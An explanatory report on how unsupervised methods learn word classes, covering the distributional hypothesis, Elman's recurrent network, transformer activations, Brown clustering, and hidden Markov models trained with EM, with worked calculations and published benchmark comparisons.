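# Learned word classes and concepts, from Brown clustering to sparse autoencoder features

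## What it means for a model to learn classes without labels

A learned class is a group of words, or of contexts in which words appear, that a computer program forms from text without being told what the groups should be. Instead of lists of nouns or medical terms, the program gets running text and a numerical goal, usually to predict the text well, and it forms the groups by optimizing for that goal. Researchers have built such programs since about 1990. Classes in this broad sense are called clusters in Brown clustering, states in hidden Markov models, topics in latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), neighbourhoods and directions in word embeddings, and features in sparse autoencoders.

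Sparse autoencoders, the newest of the five methods, sort the internal numbers of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Some researchers hope to use them to find out what these models are computing. How well that can work depends on an old problem that all five methods share. A program told to return 500 groups will do so whatever the text is like, and a person looking through them will usually find some that make sense.

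### Words and the company they keep

A model learns classes from a corpus, a body of text collected for study. A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and an occurrence is one appearance of that word in the text, so "the cat saw the dog" has four types and five occurrences. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a count of 884,647 occurrences but only 29,066 types for Shakespeare's works. Some methods sort types, so "light" always has the same class. Others sort occurrences, and can put the "light" of a lamp in a different class from the "light" of a light suitcase.

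A model can plausibly learn word classes without labels because words that appear in similar contexts tend to be similar in grammar and meaning. The linguist Zellig Harris set out this distributional idea in *Distributional Structure* (1954). He defined a word's environment as the arrangement of other elements around it in an utterance, and its distribution as the sum of all its environments. Harris compared "oculist" with "eye-doctor". As a corpus grows, the two turn up in almost the same environments, except in sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of those environments but rarely appears in others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". Roughly, the more the environments of two words differ, the more their meanings do.

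Textbooks usually pair Harris with the British linguist J. R. Firth, whose line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" is more famous. But Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, was describing a different relation from Harris's, between words that habitually appear next to each other. Firth's example is "ass", which habitually appears next to "silly" and "you", and that habit is part of its meaning. "Cows" and "milk" keep company in this sense but are not interchangeable, whereas "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are interchangeable but seldom appear side by side. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find two distinct theories of meaning in the two linguists. In practice, grouping words by shared neighbours and grouping words found near each other can produce quite different classes from the same corpus, though both methods can be called distributional.

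Membership in a class can be hard, with each item in exactly one class, or graded, with an item belonging to several classes in different amounts or sitting nearer to or farther from the center of one. Harris allowed for both. In his account, two words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes (homonyms aside), while similarity of meaning is a matter of degree.

Many of the methods also use latent variables, which are quantities that a model assumes lie behind the text but that nobody observes, such as the topic of a paragraph or the grammatical class of a word. The program infers their likely values from the words. The results warrant a little suspicion because the model's designer chooses what to assume. If the design specifies ten hidden classes, the program will estimate ten.

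### Prediction as the goal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The simplest kind estimates how likely "food" is after "Chinese" by dividing the number of times "Chinese food" occurs in the corpus by the number of times "Chinese" does.

The usual score for a language model is perplexity. Researchers take a test text that played no part in training, compute the probability that the model gives to the whole of it, invert that probability, and take the Nth root, where N is the number of words:

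perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1. Jurafsky and Martin's worked example is a language with three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three equal options every time. Another model gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue" its perplexity is about 1.89. With real text the numbers are bigger. Jurafsky and Martin trained three counting models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The one that used only the frequency of single words scored 962 on new text from the same newspaper, the one that also used the previous word scored 170, and the one that used the previous two scored 109. (Such scores are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.)

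A model that only counts word pairs has no data on most of them. Shakespeare's vocabulary allows about 844 million different pairs, but his works contain fewer than 900,000 words in total, so nearly all possible pairs never occur. Suppose a corpus contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". The counting model gives the pair a probability of zero, which is wrong. A model that had grouped "slippers" with "shoes" could instead use how often words of that class follow "ruby". Training a model to predict well therefore favors forming classes, even when the data has no class labels.

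### Elman's network

Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, gave the clearest early demonstration in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). He trained a small neural network only to predict the next word, then examined what had formed inside it. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to reduce the error in the output. Elman's network was recurrent, meaning that at each word its hidden layer (the units between input and output) received the current word plus a copy of its own values from the previous word, which was the network's only memory.

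A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words in a toy language with a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs, using templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". The sentences formed a continuous stream of 27,354 words. Each word entered the network as a string of 31 digits, with a 1 in a randomly assigned position and 0s elsewhere, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times.

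The network's error in predicting the exact next word was 0.88, only a little below the 1.0 scored by a network that always outputs zeros. The next word in such a stream is a matter of chance, so even the best predictor can only get the odds right. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with the true frequencies of each possible next word, given the sentence so far. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means the two lists of numbers have the same proportions.

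After training, Elman froze the network's connections, ran the stream through once more and saved the 150 hidden values at every word. He averaged these values for each of the 29 word types and used a clustering program to join the most similar averages into a tree. The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs split into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into small ones and large ones ("dragon", "monster", "lion"). Food and breakable things each had a branch among the inanimates.

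The model was trained without class labels, but the program that generated its sentences used 13 categories of noun and verb, and the tree recovers something close to them. The experiment shows that learning to predict can recover classes in a language built from them. English has no definitive list of classes against which to check such a result.

A technical objection, which Elman credits to Tony Plate, is that the hidden values depend on the preceding word as well as the current one. Verbs in this language follow nouns, so if you average the hidden values for "chase" and for "smash" over all their contexts, the two averages will look alike because the contexts were alike. That could happen even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering every occurrence separately, and found that no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch. This shows that each word's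 occurrences group together, but the split between nouns and verbs higher up could still come partly from traces of the preceding word, which an untrained network would also carry. Running the same clustering on the network before training would have been the better control, but Elman reports no such run.

Elman tested the trained network on an invented word, "zog". He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout a new set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. "Zog" landed in the tree where "man" had been. Elman took this to illustrate how a learner might guess at a new word from its context, which seems fair. But the input digit for "zog" had been zero throughout training, so its connections had never changed. Its position must have come almost entirely from the words before it, not from anything the network had learned about "zog" itself.

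Clustering single occurrences also separated "boy" at the start of a sentence from "boy" at the end, and did the same for "girl". Each occurrence's 150 numbers encoded the word, its class and some of its context. Elman called the resulting hierarchy "soft", meaning that classes were regions in a space, some far apart and some with blurred edges.

The finding also held beyond that vocabulary. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same type of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, which is a small diagram of permitted moves from one symbol to the next. The network's hidden states clustered according to the path taken through the diagram so far, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction. These clusters are classes of contexts, and they formed without any word meanings.

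Whether classes like these amount to meaning is a separate dispute. Jay McClelland compared the task of Elman's network to learning a language by listening to the radio, since nothing connects the words to the world. Sahlgren (2021) argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning if one accepts the assumptions of the distributional approach. This report can leave the dispute open, because whether a class recurs reliably does not depend on which view is correct.

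### Transformers and their activations

Large language models do the same task as Elman's network but are much larger. Llama 3.1 405B, an example from Jurafsky and Martin, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, which the lecture notes *Transformers* describe as a learned weighted average. The vector at one position takes in information from other positions, in proportions that depend on the vectors themselves. The second is a feed-forward step, which processes just one token at a time, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman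 (2025). The layer adds the results of both steps to the running vector at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

A large model produces a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. Each activation is the counterpart of Elman's 150 hidden values. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as hard-to-understand numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a grammatical role or a coding error, and then check whether changing the pattern changes the output.

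Reading the numbers one at a time mostly fails. Liu, Lin and Sun (2020), in *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing*, trace the reason to Geoffrey Hinton's 1984 idea of distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern across many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Elman had also noted that a single unit in the small network might mean nothing in isolation. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers.

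### Language, method, settings or chance

Suppose a program sorts the words in real English text into classes and puts "dragon", "monster" and "lion" together. The three words may occur in similar contexts across English. The method could also have forced the grouping, because a program that must put every word type in exactly one class can't also put "lion" with "zebra", even if half its uses belong there. With twice as many classes available, the program might have put "lion" in a different class from the other two. Many of these programs also start from random numbers, so the class may have formed by chance in one run.

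Harris wrote in 1954 that several descriptions of a language may fit the same facts equally well, and that one should ask what stays the same under all of them. Harris also distinguished between whether a structure exists in the language and whether it exists in the speakers. The same distinction applies to a neural network. A class can exist in the text, and even be visible in the network's activations, without the network using it.

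The way to tell the explanations apart is to change one thing and see which classes come back.

- **Seed.** The seed is the random starting point of a training run. A class that disappears under a new seed was at least partly luck. One that returns could still be an artefact of the method, because every run shares the method.
- **Number of classes.** Harris suggested a test of this sort: split the verbs into transitive and intransitive, and see whether the whole description gets simpler.
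- **Data.** Jurafsky and Martin's counts from a restaurant-enquiry system in Berkeley, California, show what is at stake. After "eat" comes a noun or an adjective, usually, and that is English grammar. A quarter of the sentences begin with "I", because people were asking an assistant for things. "Chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "English" does, which is a fact about where Berkeley's callers wanted to have dinner. A change of corpus should preserve the grammar and could easily lose the rest.
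- **Architecture.** A recurrent network and a transformer can learn from the same text, and a class that appears in both is harder to blame on either design.
- **Scale.** Language models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions, and a class in a small model may split, merge or vanish in a large one.

Stability is the probability that a class found in one run appears again when a specified condition changes. The condition has to be specified because a class can appear with every random seed and still disappear when the corpus changes. Measured stability also depends on the rule for deciding when two classes are the same. If one run returns "dragon, monster, lion" and the next returns "dragon, monster, lion, wolf", a strict rule treats these as different classes, while a lenient rule treats them as the same class.

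## Brown clustering: one class for each word

Brown clustering sorts a vocabulary into a fixed number of classes by joining words that have similar immediate neighbours. Each word type belongs to exactly one class. Brown, deSouza and colleagues introduced the method in 1992 in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, while working on speech recognition at IBM. A speech recognizer needs a language model to choose between strings of words that sound alike, but most word sequences are too rare for reliable counts. In 366 million words of English, the team found only 14.5 million of the 68 billion possible pairs of adjacent words, and more than half of the pairs they found occurred only once.

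They addressed this by pooling the counts of similar words, such as "Thursday" and "Friday". These two words have much the same neighbours, although "Thank God it's" is usually followed by "Friday".

### The class-based bigram model

A bigram model predicts each word from the word before it. The class-based version first predicts the next class from the current class, and then the word from its class:

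P(w₂ | w₁) = P(c₂ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the classes of the words w₁ and w₂, and both factors come from counting. The first is how often a word of class c₂ follows a word of class c₁. The second is the share of class c₂'s occurrences that are the word w₂. A pair missing from the corpus, such as "ruby slippers", can still have a probability above zero.

The model is also far smaller. With V word types, a word bigram model has V² − 1 independent parameters, whereas a model with C classes has C² − 1 + V − C. For IBM's vocabulary of 260,741 types and 1,000 classes, that is about 1.26 million parameters instead of 68 billion. But the model distinguishes words in the same class only by their overall frequency. If "John" and "George" share a class, the model makes identical predictions about what comes after either name.

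### Why the best classes share the most information

The natural way to choose the classes is to look for the assignment that gives the training text the highest probability. Brown and colleagues showed that, for a long text, this is the same as maximizing the average mutual information between adjacent classes, which is the average number of bits of information that a word's class gives about the class of the next word.

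Start with L, the average log probability per word. If P(w₁w₂) is the share of adjacent pairs in the text that are w₁ followed by w₂, then

L = Σ P(w₁w₂) log [P(c₂ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂)]

Each word has only one class, so P(w₂ | c₂) is just P(w₂) / P(c₂). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

L = Σ P(w₁w₂) log [P(c₂ | c₁) / P(c₂)] + Σ P(w₁w₂) log P(w₂)

The logarithm in the first sum depends only on the classes, so the sum can run over pairs of classes instead of pairs of words. In the second sum, adding up over all the possible first words leaves only the frequency of the second. The result is

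L = Σ P(c₁c₂) log [P(c₁c₂) / (P(c₁) P(c₂))] + Σ P(w) log P(w) = I − H

I is the average mutual information. H is the entropy of the word frequencies, which measures how unpredictable a word is without context. H stays the same however you sort the words into classes, so the classes that maximize I also maximize L.

The logarithm inside I is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two classes, which measures how much more often they occur side by side than they would by chance. PMI can also be computed for a pair of words. In 60 million words from the Canadian parliament, "Humpty Dumpty" had a PMI of 22.5 bits, meaning that the pair occurred about six million times as often as it would if "Humpty" and "Dumpty" occurred independently.

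A text of eight words is enough to see the calculation at work. Suppose the text runs in a circle, so that the last word leads back to the first:

the cat the dog a cat a dog

Each of the four word types makes up a quarter of the text. The eight adjacent pairs are all different, so each has a probability of 1/8, compared with 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 if adjacent words were independent. Each pair is therefore twice as common as expected by chance, so the average mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

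Merging "the" with "a" creates a class that makes up half the text and comes both before and after "cat" and "dog". Each of these four pairs has a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/8 by chance. The ratio is still 2, so the mutual information is still one bit. The merge loses no information because "the" and "a" have the same neighbours.

If "the" is merged with "cat" instead, the new class follows itself in a quarter of all adjacent word pairs, as chance predicts for a class that makes up half the text. Its pairs with "a" and "dog" are also at chance level. Only "a dog" and "dog a" are still twice as common as chance predicts, and they contribute 1/8 of a bit each, leaving 0.25 bit in total.

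The word frequencies have an entropy of 2 bits, so the model's perplexity is 2 after the good merge (2 to the power of 2 − 1) and about 3.4 after the bad one. A model that ignored context would have a perplexity of 4. Merging "cat" with "dog" after the good merge also loses no mutual information, so the mutual information between adjacent classes is still 1 bit when only two classes, articles and nouns, remain.

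Merging classes never increases the mutual information. The training text therefore provides no basis for preferring fewer classes, so the researcher has to choose the number.

This calculation uses the classes of neighbouring words, so two words can belong in the same class without sharing many neighbours. *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (2024), which adapts the same objective for training a transformer, gives the example of "police" and "professor". They occur with different words, but with the same classes of words.

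### Merging words into a tree

Brown and colleagues knew of no practical way to find the best classes, or even to confirm that a given set was the best. According to *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023), that problem persists, because there are so many ways to divide a vocabulary. The IBM program was therefore greedy, meaning that it made whichever move looked best at the time:

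1. Put every word type in a class of its own.
2. Work out how much mutual information each possible merge of two classes would lose, and make the merge that loses least.
3. Repeat until C classes remain.
4. Go through the vocabulary, moving each word to whichever class gives the highest mutual information, until no single move helps.

The last step repairs some early merges that turned out badly. Moving two words at once might improve the classes further, but the team judged that this search would take too much computation.

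Without stored results, the merging takes a number of operations that grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size. Storing partial sums and updating them after each merge reduces this to the third power, which was fast enough for a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

For larger vocabularies, Brown et al. used a shortcut. The program sorts the words by frequency and gives each of the C most frequent words its own class. It then adds the next most frequent word as an extra class and merges the two classes whose merger loses the least average mutual information. It repeats this step until every word has a class, so it never compares more than C + 1 classes at a time.

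If merging continues past C classes until only one is left, the merges form a binary tree. The whole vocabulary is at the root, and words with similar neighbours in the text are on nearby branches. In a tree of the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of office correspondence, "day", "year", "week", "month", "quarter" and "half" share a branch. Each class can be identified by its path from the root, written as a string with 0 for each left turn and 1 for each right turn. Later programs have used these strings, cut to various lengths, as features for tasks such as finding names in text. The tree is usually lopsided. Derczynski and Chester (2016), in *Generalised Brown Clustering and Roll-Up Feature Generation*, explain that some words are much more alike than others, so the merges in one part of the tree can all come before those in another.

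### The 1992 experiment

The IBM team used the shortcut to sort 260,741 word types into 1,000 classes, based on a training text of 365,893,263 words. They then built one model that predicted each word from the previous two words, and another that predicted it from the classes of those two words. They tested the models on the Brown corpus (not named after Peter Brown), a million words of varied English. The word model had a perplexity of 244, the class model 271, and a mixture of the two 236.

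The classes on their own made prediction worse, but adding them to a word model improved it by about 3 percent. The class model did need only about a third of the word model's storage, though, and its training text covered more of the sequences likely to appear in new text. The team expected 14.7 percent of the three-word sequences in new text to be missing from the training text, but only 3.8 percent of the three-class sequences.

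In *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, Lee (1997) suggested that the gain was small because the shortcut had narrowed the search too much and missed better classes. Later results make this less likely. In *On Efficient Training of Word Classes*, Botros, Irie and colleagues compared the shortcut with the exchange algorithm, which starts with a complete set of classes and improves it by moving words between them. They trained on 27 million words of French and mixed each class model with a word model. With 1,000 classes, the perplexity was 136.1 for the shortcut, between 135.5 and 135.9 for versions of the exchange algorithm, and 148.7 for the word model alone.

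Changing the search made almost no difference there, and the classes cut perplexity by more than 8 percent. IBM's corpus was over 13 times larger, which probably explains more of its small gain than its search method does, since a word model trained on more text has fewer gaps for classes to fill. Both searches are greedy, however, so both could miss much better classes.

The paper is better known for its lists of classes. One table shows classes that the team found particularly interesting, and another shows classes picked at random. These are the first few words of some of them:

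| Chosen by the team | Picked at random |
|---|---|
| Friday, Monday, Thursday, Wednesday | little, prima, moment's, trifle |
| June, March, July, April | Minister, mover, Sydneys, Minster |
| feet, miles, pounds, degrees | force, ethic, stoppage, force's |
| that, tha, theat | aware, unaware, unsure, cognizant |

The class "that, tha, theat" is impressive in its way, because the program grouped a word with its typing errors using only counts of neighbouring words. The randomly selected classes are much more mixed, and a generous reader might accept about half of the twenty as categories.

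Most of the odd classes probably arise because their words often follow the same word. "Minister" and "mover" both follow "prime", "force", "ethic" and "stoppage" all follow "work", and "little", "trifle" and "tad" all follow "a". These classes are reasonable by the method's own standard, since a single very common neighbour can outweigh every other difference between two words. They are less reasonable as descriptions of English, and Brown and colleagues doubted that "Minister" and "mover" should be interchangeable in a model.

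Even the table of randomly chosen classes favors the method more than it appears to. The average class had 260 words, but the tables show no more than the ten most frequent words from each and omit any word that occurs fewer than ten times.

### Near neighbours and distant ones

The kind of class you get depends on how far from the word you look. The 1992 paper includes the first version of this finding, which applies to most later methods. The classes in the table above come from adjacent words and are largely grammatical. A class may contain only units of measurement or only first names, but its members nearly always fit the same slot in a sentence.

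For a second set of classes, the team looked at which words occur near each other, rather than directly next to each other. They counted the words in a 1,001-word window centered on the target word, but ignored the middle five positions so that fixed phrases such as "Humpty Dumpty" would not dominate. Then they grouped words in much the same way as before. The new classes included "attorney, counsel, trial, court, judge"; "wall, ceiling, walls, enclosure, roof"; and "write, writes, writing, written, wrote, pen".

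These classes group words by topic. "Pen" can't replace "wrote" in any sentence, but the two appear in the same passages. The two kinds of class differ much as Harris's interchangeable words differ from Firth's words that occur together. The same research team produced both kinds with similar calculations, mainly by changing what counted as a neighbour. The evidence is only illustrative, because the team chose topical examples that were interesting and published no random sample of them.

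### One class for every use of a word

In one of the randomly picked classes, "object" appears with "apologize" and "avow". That makes sense for the verb, as in "I object". But each word type has only one class, so the model also predicts a verb's neighbours around the noun in "a heavy object". The program combines the neighbours from all of a word's uses and chooses a class based on the total. That class may suit the most common use and misrepresent the others. Elman's network, by contrast, gave each occurrence of a word its own set of numbers.

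*A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Class-Based N-Gram Models of Natural Language* describes the model behind Brown clustering as essentially a hidden Markov model in which each word can come from only one state. Lee instead let a word type belong to several classes with different probabilities. In one experiment, Lee clustered the 64 nouns that appeared most often as the object of "fire" in a year of Associated Press news. The first split separated weapons from employees. A second split divided the weapons into things people shoot and things they shoot with. "Rocket" was close to the center of both groups, but Brown clustering would have had to put it in only one.

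Rare words are a more basic difficulty. In IBM's vocabulary, 36,789 words occurred only once in the training text, and another 55,225 never occurred. The method still had to assign each of them to one of the 1,000 classes, although it relies on counts of neighbouring words and had no such counts for the words that never occurred.

Ciosici, Derczynski and Assent (2019), in *Quantifying the morphosyntactic content of Brown Clusters*, measured how word rarity affects the classes, using English, French and Czech texts with hand-labelled parts of speech. They sorted the words into 18 classes with the exchange algorithm, and report that Brown's merging follows the same pattern. Between 55 and 62 percent of word types matched the most common part of speech in their class. Across their experiments, about 85 percent of the types that didn't match occurred fewer than five times. Excluding all words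 that occurred fewer than five times raised the 18-class scores to between 68 and 78 percent, but it also removed at least three quarters of each vocabulary.

The test was easier than it sounds, because the team had already tagged each word with its part of speech. The program therefore treated the noun "object" and the verb "object" as separate types and could assign them to different classes.

### Ties, order and settings

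Brown clustering uses no random numbers, so the same program run twice on the same text should return the same classes. Changing the seed therefore can't show how much of the result is luck. But some choices are still arbitrary. In the eight-word text, merging "the" with "a" loses no mutual information, and neither does merging "cat" with "dog". If you ask for three classes, the program can make only one of those merges, and the text gives no reason to prefer either.

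The 1992 paper gives no rule for breaking such ties. Ciosici (2015), in *Improving Quality of Hierarchical Clustering for Large Data Series*, showed how this can affect the results, using two tiny texts with the same word counts and the same counts of adjacent pairs. Two implementations of the algorithm, set to produce three classes, gave three different sets of classes in total. One set put "likes" in a class with "the", while another put it with "cats", "dog" and "sports". The mutual information varied only from 1.12 to 1.14 bits, so sets of classes that look quite different to a reader can score nearly the same on the measure the algorithm optimizes.

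The shortcut also makes the result depend on the order in which words are placed. If "dog" is placed before "smelly" and the other adjectives that usually precede it, and never occurs next to any word already placed, then merging it with any class loses no mutual information, so it goes into a more or less arbitrary one. When "smelly" is placed later, its strong link with "dog" counts as a link with that whole class, which distorts the merges that follow. Ciosici notes that the original paper never justifies taking words in order of frequency, although the choice presumably helps, since frequent words have more neighbours to compare.

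Derczynski and Chester found that some of the damage is avoidable. In the shortcut, the number of classes the researcher wants also limits how many the program can compare at once, so asking for few classes narrows the search. They set the two numbers separately, then tested the resulting classes as the only clues for finding names in news text. Both missed names and false alarms lowered the score, which was out of 100. With 160 classes, widening the search to 2,560 classes raised the score from 23.9 to 42.9, but with 1,000 classes the gain was less than two points.

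Researchers had mostly chosen the number of classes by habit. Derczynski, Chester and Bøgh (2015), in *Tune Your Brown Clustering, Please*, report that nearly every published use had 800 or 1,000 classes, and that the usual setting was never the best in their tests. On eight million words of news, the name-finding score was 43.0 with 1,000 classes, 46.1 with 5,120, and slightly lower with twice as many. More text didn't always improve the score either. With 1,000 classes built from tweets, it peaked at 54.2 with 32 million words and fell to 51.7 with 64 million.

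A single run can produce both coherent and incoherent classes. In a set of 1,000 classes that other researchers had built from tweets, one class consists almost entirely of spellings of "can", such as "cann" and "caaan", while another contains "ii", "provoking", "dost" and "apt-get" (a software command). Derczynski and colleagues suggest that 1,000 classes may have been too few, so that leftover words had to share a class.

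They also observe that the trees "vary almost chaotically" from one type of text or size of corpus to another. Their experiments measured how useful the classes were, not how many of them recurred. Two sets of classes could lead to the same name-finding score while having few classes in common.

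## Hidden Markov models: one class for each occurrence

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns a class to each occurrence of a word, so "run" can be a noun in "the run" and a verb in "to run". It treats a text as the output of a machine that passes through a series of hidden states and produces one word in each. The states are the classes. (Brown clustering is the special case in which a word type always has the same state.)

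The model has two sets of probabilities. A transition probability is the chance that one state follows another, such as a noun after an article. An emission probability is the chance that a state produces a particular word. For words x₁ … x_N and states y₁ … y_N, the model multiplies the two at every position:

P(x, y) = ∏ P(yᵢ | yᵢ₋₁) × P(xᵢ | yᵢ)

Suppose the noun state emits "run" with probability 0.001 and the verb state emits it with probability 0.004. After "the", the next state is a noun with probability 0.9 and a verb with probability 0.1. There are two ways to produce "the run":

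- noun: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- verb: 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004

The noun's share of the total is 0.0009 / 0.0013, so this "run" is a noun with probability 0.69. After "to", the transition probabilities are 0.1 for a noun and 0.9 for a verb, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.97 that "run" is a verb. The full method, called the forward-backward algorithm, also uses the words that come afterwards.

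### Expectation-maximization

With unlabelled text, nobody supplies these probabilities. You could count them if you knew the state behind each word, and you could work out the states if you knew the probabilities. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets around this by starting from a guess and improving it:

1. Choose the number of states and give every probability a starting value, with small random differences between states. (If all the states started out identical, they would stay identical.)
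2. Expectation: use the current probabilities to work out how likely each state is at each word, and add up these fractions as if they were counts. "Run" after "the" adds 0.69 to the noun state's count for "run" and 0.31 to the verb state's.
3. Maximization: turn the counts into new probabilities. The new emission probability of a word is its count in a state divided by the state's total count. The new transition probability is the expected number of times one state follows another, divided by the first state's total.
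4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of the text stops rising.

If "run" occurs only twice, once after "the" and once after "to", its count for the noun state is 0.69 + 0.03 = 0.72. If the noun state's total count is 600, the new emission probability is 0.72 / 600 = 0.0012, up from 0.001.

No round of EM lowers the probability that the model assigns to the text. But EM can end at a local maximum, where no small change helps even though a very different set of states would do better. The starting values determine which local maximum it reaches. The program identifies the finished states only by number, such as state 7 and state 31, and people add labels like "noun" and "verb" afterward.

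### Even states and uneven grammar

Researchers usually judge the states against hand-tagged parts of speech, so they must first match states to tags. Many-to-one scoring gives each state the tag it most often coincides with, even if several states get the same tag, and reports the share of word occurrences tagged correctly. One-to-one scoring allows each tag only one state, and word occurrences in any leftover states count as wrong.

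Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, used both scores on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, hand-labeled using a set of 45 tags. ("POS" stands for part of speech.) Johnson ran EM ten times with 50 states, each time from a different random start and for 1,000 rounds. Each run took two and a half days. The runs averaged 62 percent on the many-to-one score but only 40 percent on the one-to-one score.

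The gap arises because EM spreads the words fairly evenly over the states, while real parts of speech vary greatly in frequency. Six tags, for common and proper nouns, prepositions, determiners and adjectives, cover more than 55 percent of the corpus. With 50 states of roughly similar size, the nouns have to be split among several, which lowers the one-to-one score but not the many-to-one score. The training goal probably causes the evenness, because splitting a huge class such as nouns improves the prediction of far more words than reserving a state for a rare tag.

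The one-to-one score also varied between runs, from 38 to 45 percent. Some scores shifted by about five points after several hundred rounds, so stopping a run early could have led to a different conclusion. As with Brown clusters, runs with similar scores could produce quite different classes.

Johnson tried two remedies. One was a sparse prior, an extra term that favors states with only a few common words and a few common successors. In the better of the two versions tested, the prior changes only the maximization step. The program adds a small constant to each expected count, then applies a function that takes about 0.5 off large counts. With a constant of 0.1, a count of 1,000 hardly changes, but a count of 1 loses about a third. Small counts therefore shrink with each round, and some states end up with no words. The one-to-one score rose to 47 percent, but the many-to-one score fell to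 50 percent. A much smaller constant for the emissions, which should have made them even sparser, gave 42 percent one-to-one and 60 percent many-to-one, not far from plain EM. The runs remained just as sensitive to their starting points, although Johnson had hoped the prior would lead different runs to a common solution.

The other remedy was to use fewer states. With 25, plain EM scored 46 percent one-to-one and 56 percent many-to-one, in a quarter of the time. With ten, it scored 41 and 43. Using 25 states means giving up on the rare tags to do better on the common ones. Johnson could tell that 25 was a better choice than 50 only because the corpus already had tags, so the number of states can't be chosen this way for a language without a tagged corpus.

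### A better starting point

If EM stops at the nearest local maximum, a better start should lead to better classes. Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) tested this on Hebrew and English in *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*. Their task was easier than Johnson's because the program had a dictionary of the tags each word could have. Its states therefore had names from the outset, and it only had to choose among each word's possible tags.

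A Hebrew word had 2.7 possible analyses on average. For example, one string of letters can mean either "boy" or "gave birth". To estimate how common each reading was, the team counted related forms, such as "boys" and "the boy" for the noun and "she gave birth" for the verb. They then refined the estimates using neighbouring words. EM got 85.5 percent of the full analyses right when it started with all of a word's analyses equally likely. Starting from the team's estimates raised this to 88.0 percent, and adding transition probabilities from 10,000 hand-tagged words raised it to 89.4 percent. In English, with 17 tags and a complete dictionary, a similar method raised accuracy from 88.7 to 93.3 percent.

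Rules that the team wrote from their knowledge of Hebrew grammar, such as one that barred most verbs from following another verb, were less useful. They added 0.3 points on their own but lowered the score when combined with the better start. About 5 percent of the sentences in the corpus broke the rules.

The text and the algorithm were the same throughout, so some of the grammar in the result must have come from the starting values. When those values are random, that part of the result depends on chance.

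### Why the oldest method held up

Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, compared seven systems on the same newspaper corpus. None of them had a dictionary. Besides the two mapping scores, the team used V-measure, which combines how far each class sticks to one tag (h) with how far each tag sticks to one class (c):

h = 1 − H(tag | class) / H(tag)

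c = 1 − H(class | tag) / H(class)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H is entropy, as in the section on Brown clustering, and H(tag | class) is the uncertainty that remains about the tag once you know the class. The team preferred V-measure because the mapping scores depend heavily on the number of classes. When they increased the number of Brown classes to 200, the many-to-one score rose to almost 85 percent, and giving every occurrence its own class would raise it to 100 percent. The one-to-one score peaked at 25 to 30 classes, although there were 45 tags.

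These are the results for the six systems that they set to produce 45 classes:

| Method | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clustering (1992) | 67.8 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 10 minutes |
| Similar clustering plus spelling (2003) | 71.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 | 40 minutes |
| HMM with sparse prior, by random sampling (2007) | 63.2 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 4 hours |
| HMM with sparse prior, Johnson's version (2007) | 50.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 10 hours |
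| HMM with direct limits on sparsity (2009) | 62.4 | 43.2 | 54.8 | 10 hours on 16 cores |
| HMM plus spelling (2010) | 73.9 | 53.3 | 67.7 | 40 hours on 16 cores |

The seventh system set the number of classes automatically, at 568, so its mapping scores aren't comparable. Brown clustering took ten minutes and beat three of the four HMMs on every measure. Only the two systems that also used spelling, such as word endings, did better. The ranking changed with the language. On translations of George Orwell's *1984*, the 2003 method clearly led, and every system did best on English.

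Christodoulopoulos and colleagues attribute the 2003 method's lead over Brown clustering to its use of spelling, but they don't test why Brown clustering beats most of the HMMs. Restricting each word type to one class probably helps. English words have only about 1.4 possible tags on average, so the restriction is usually harmless, and it prevents a common word from being scattered over many states. An HMM can put the noun "run" and the verb "run" in different classes, but it can also separate uses of a word that are grammatically the same.

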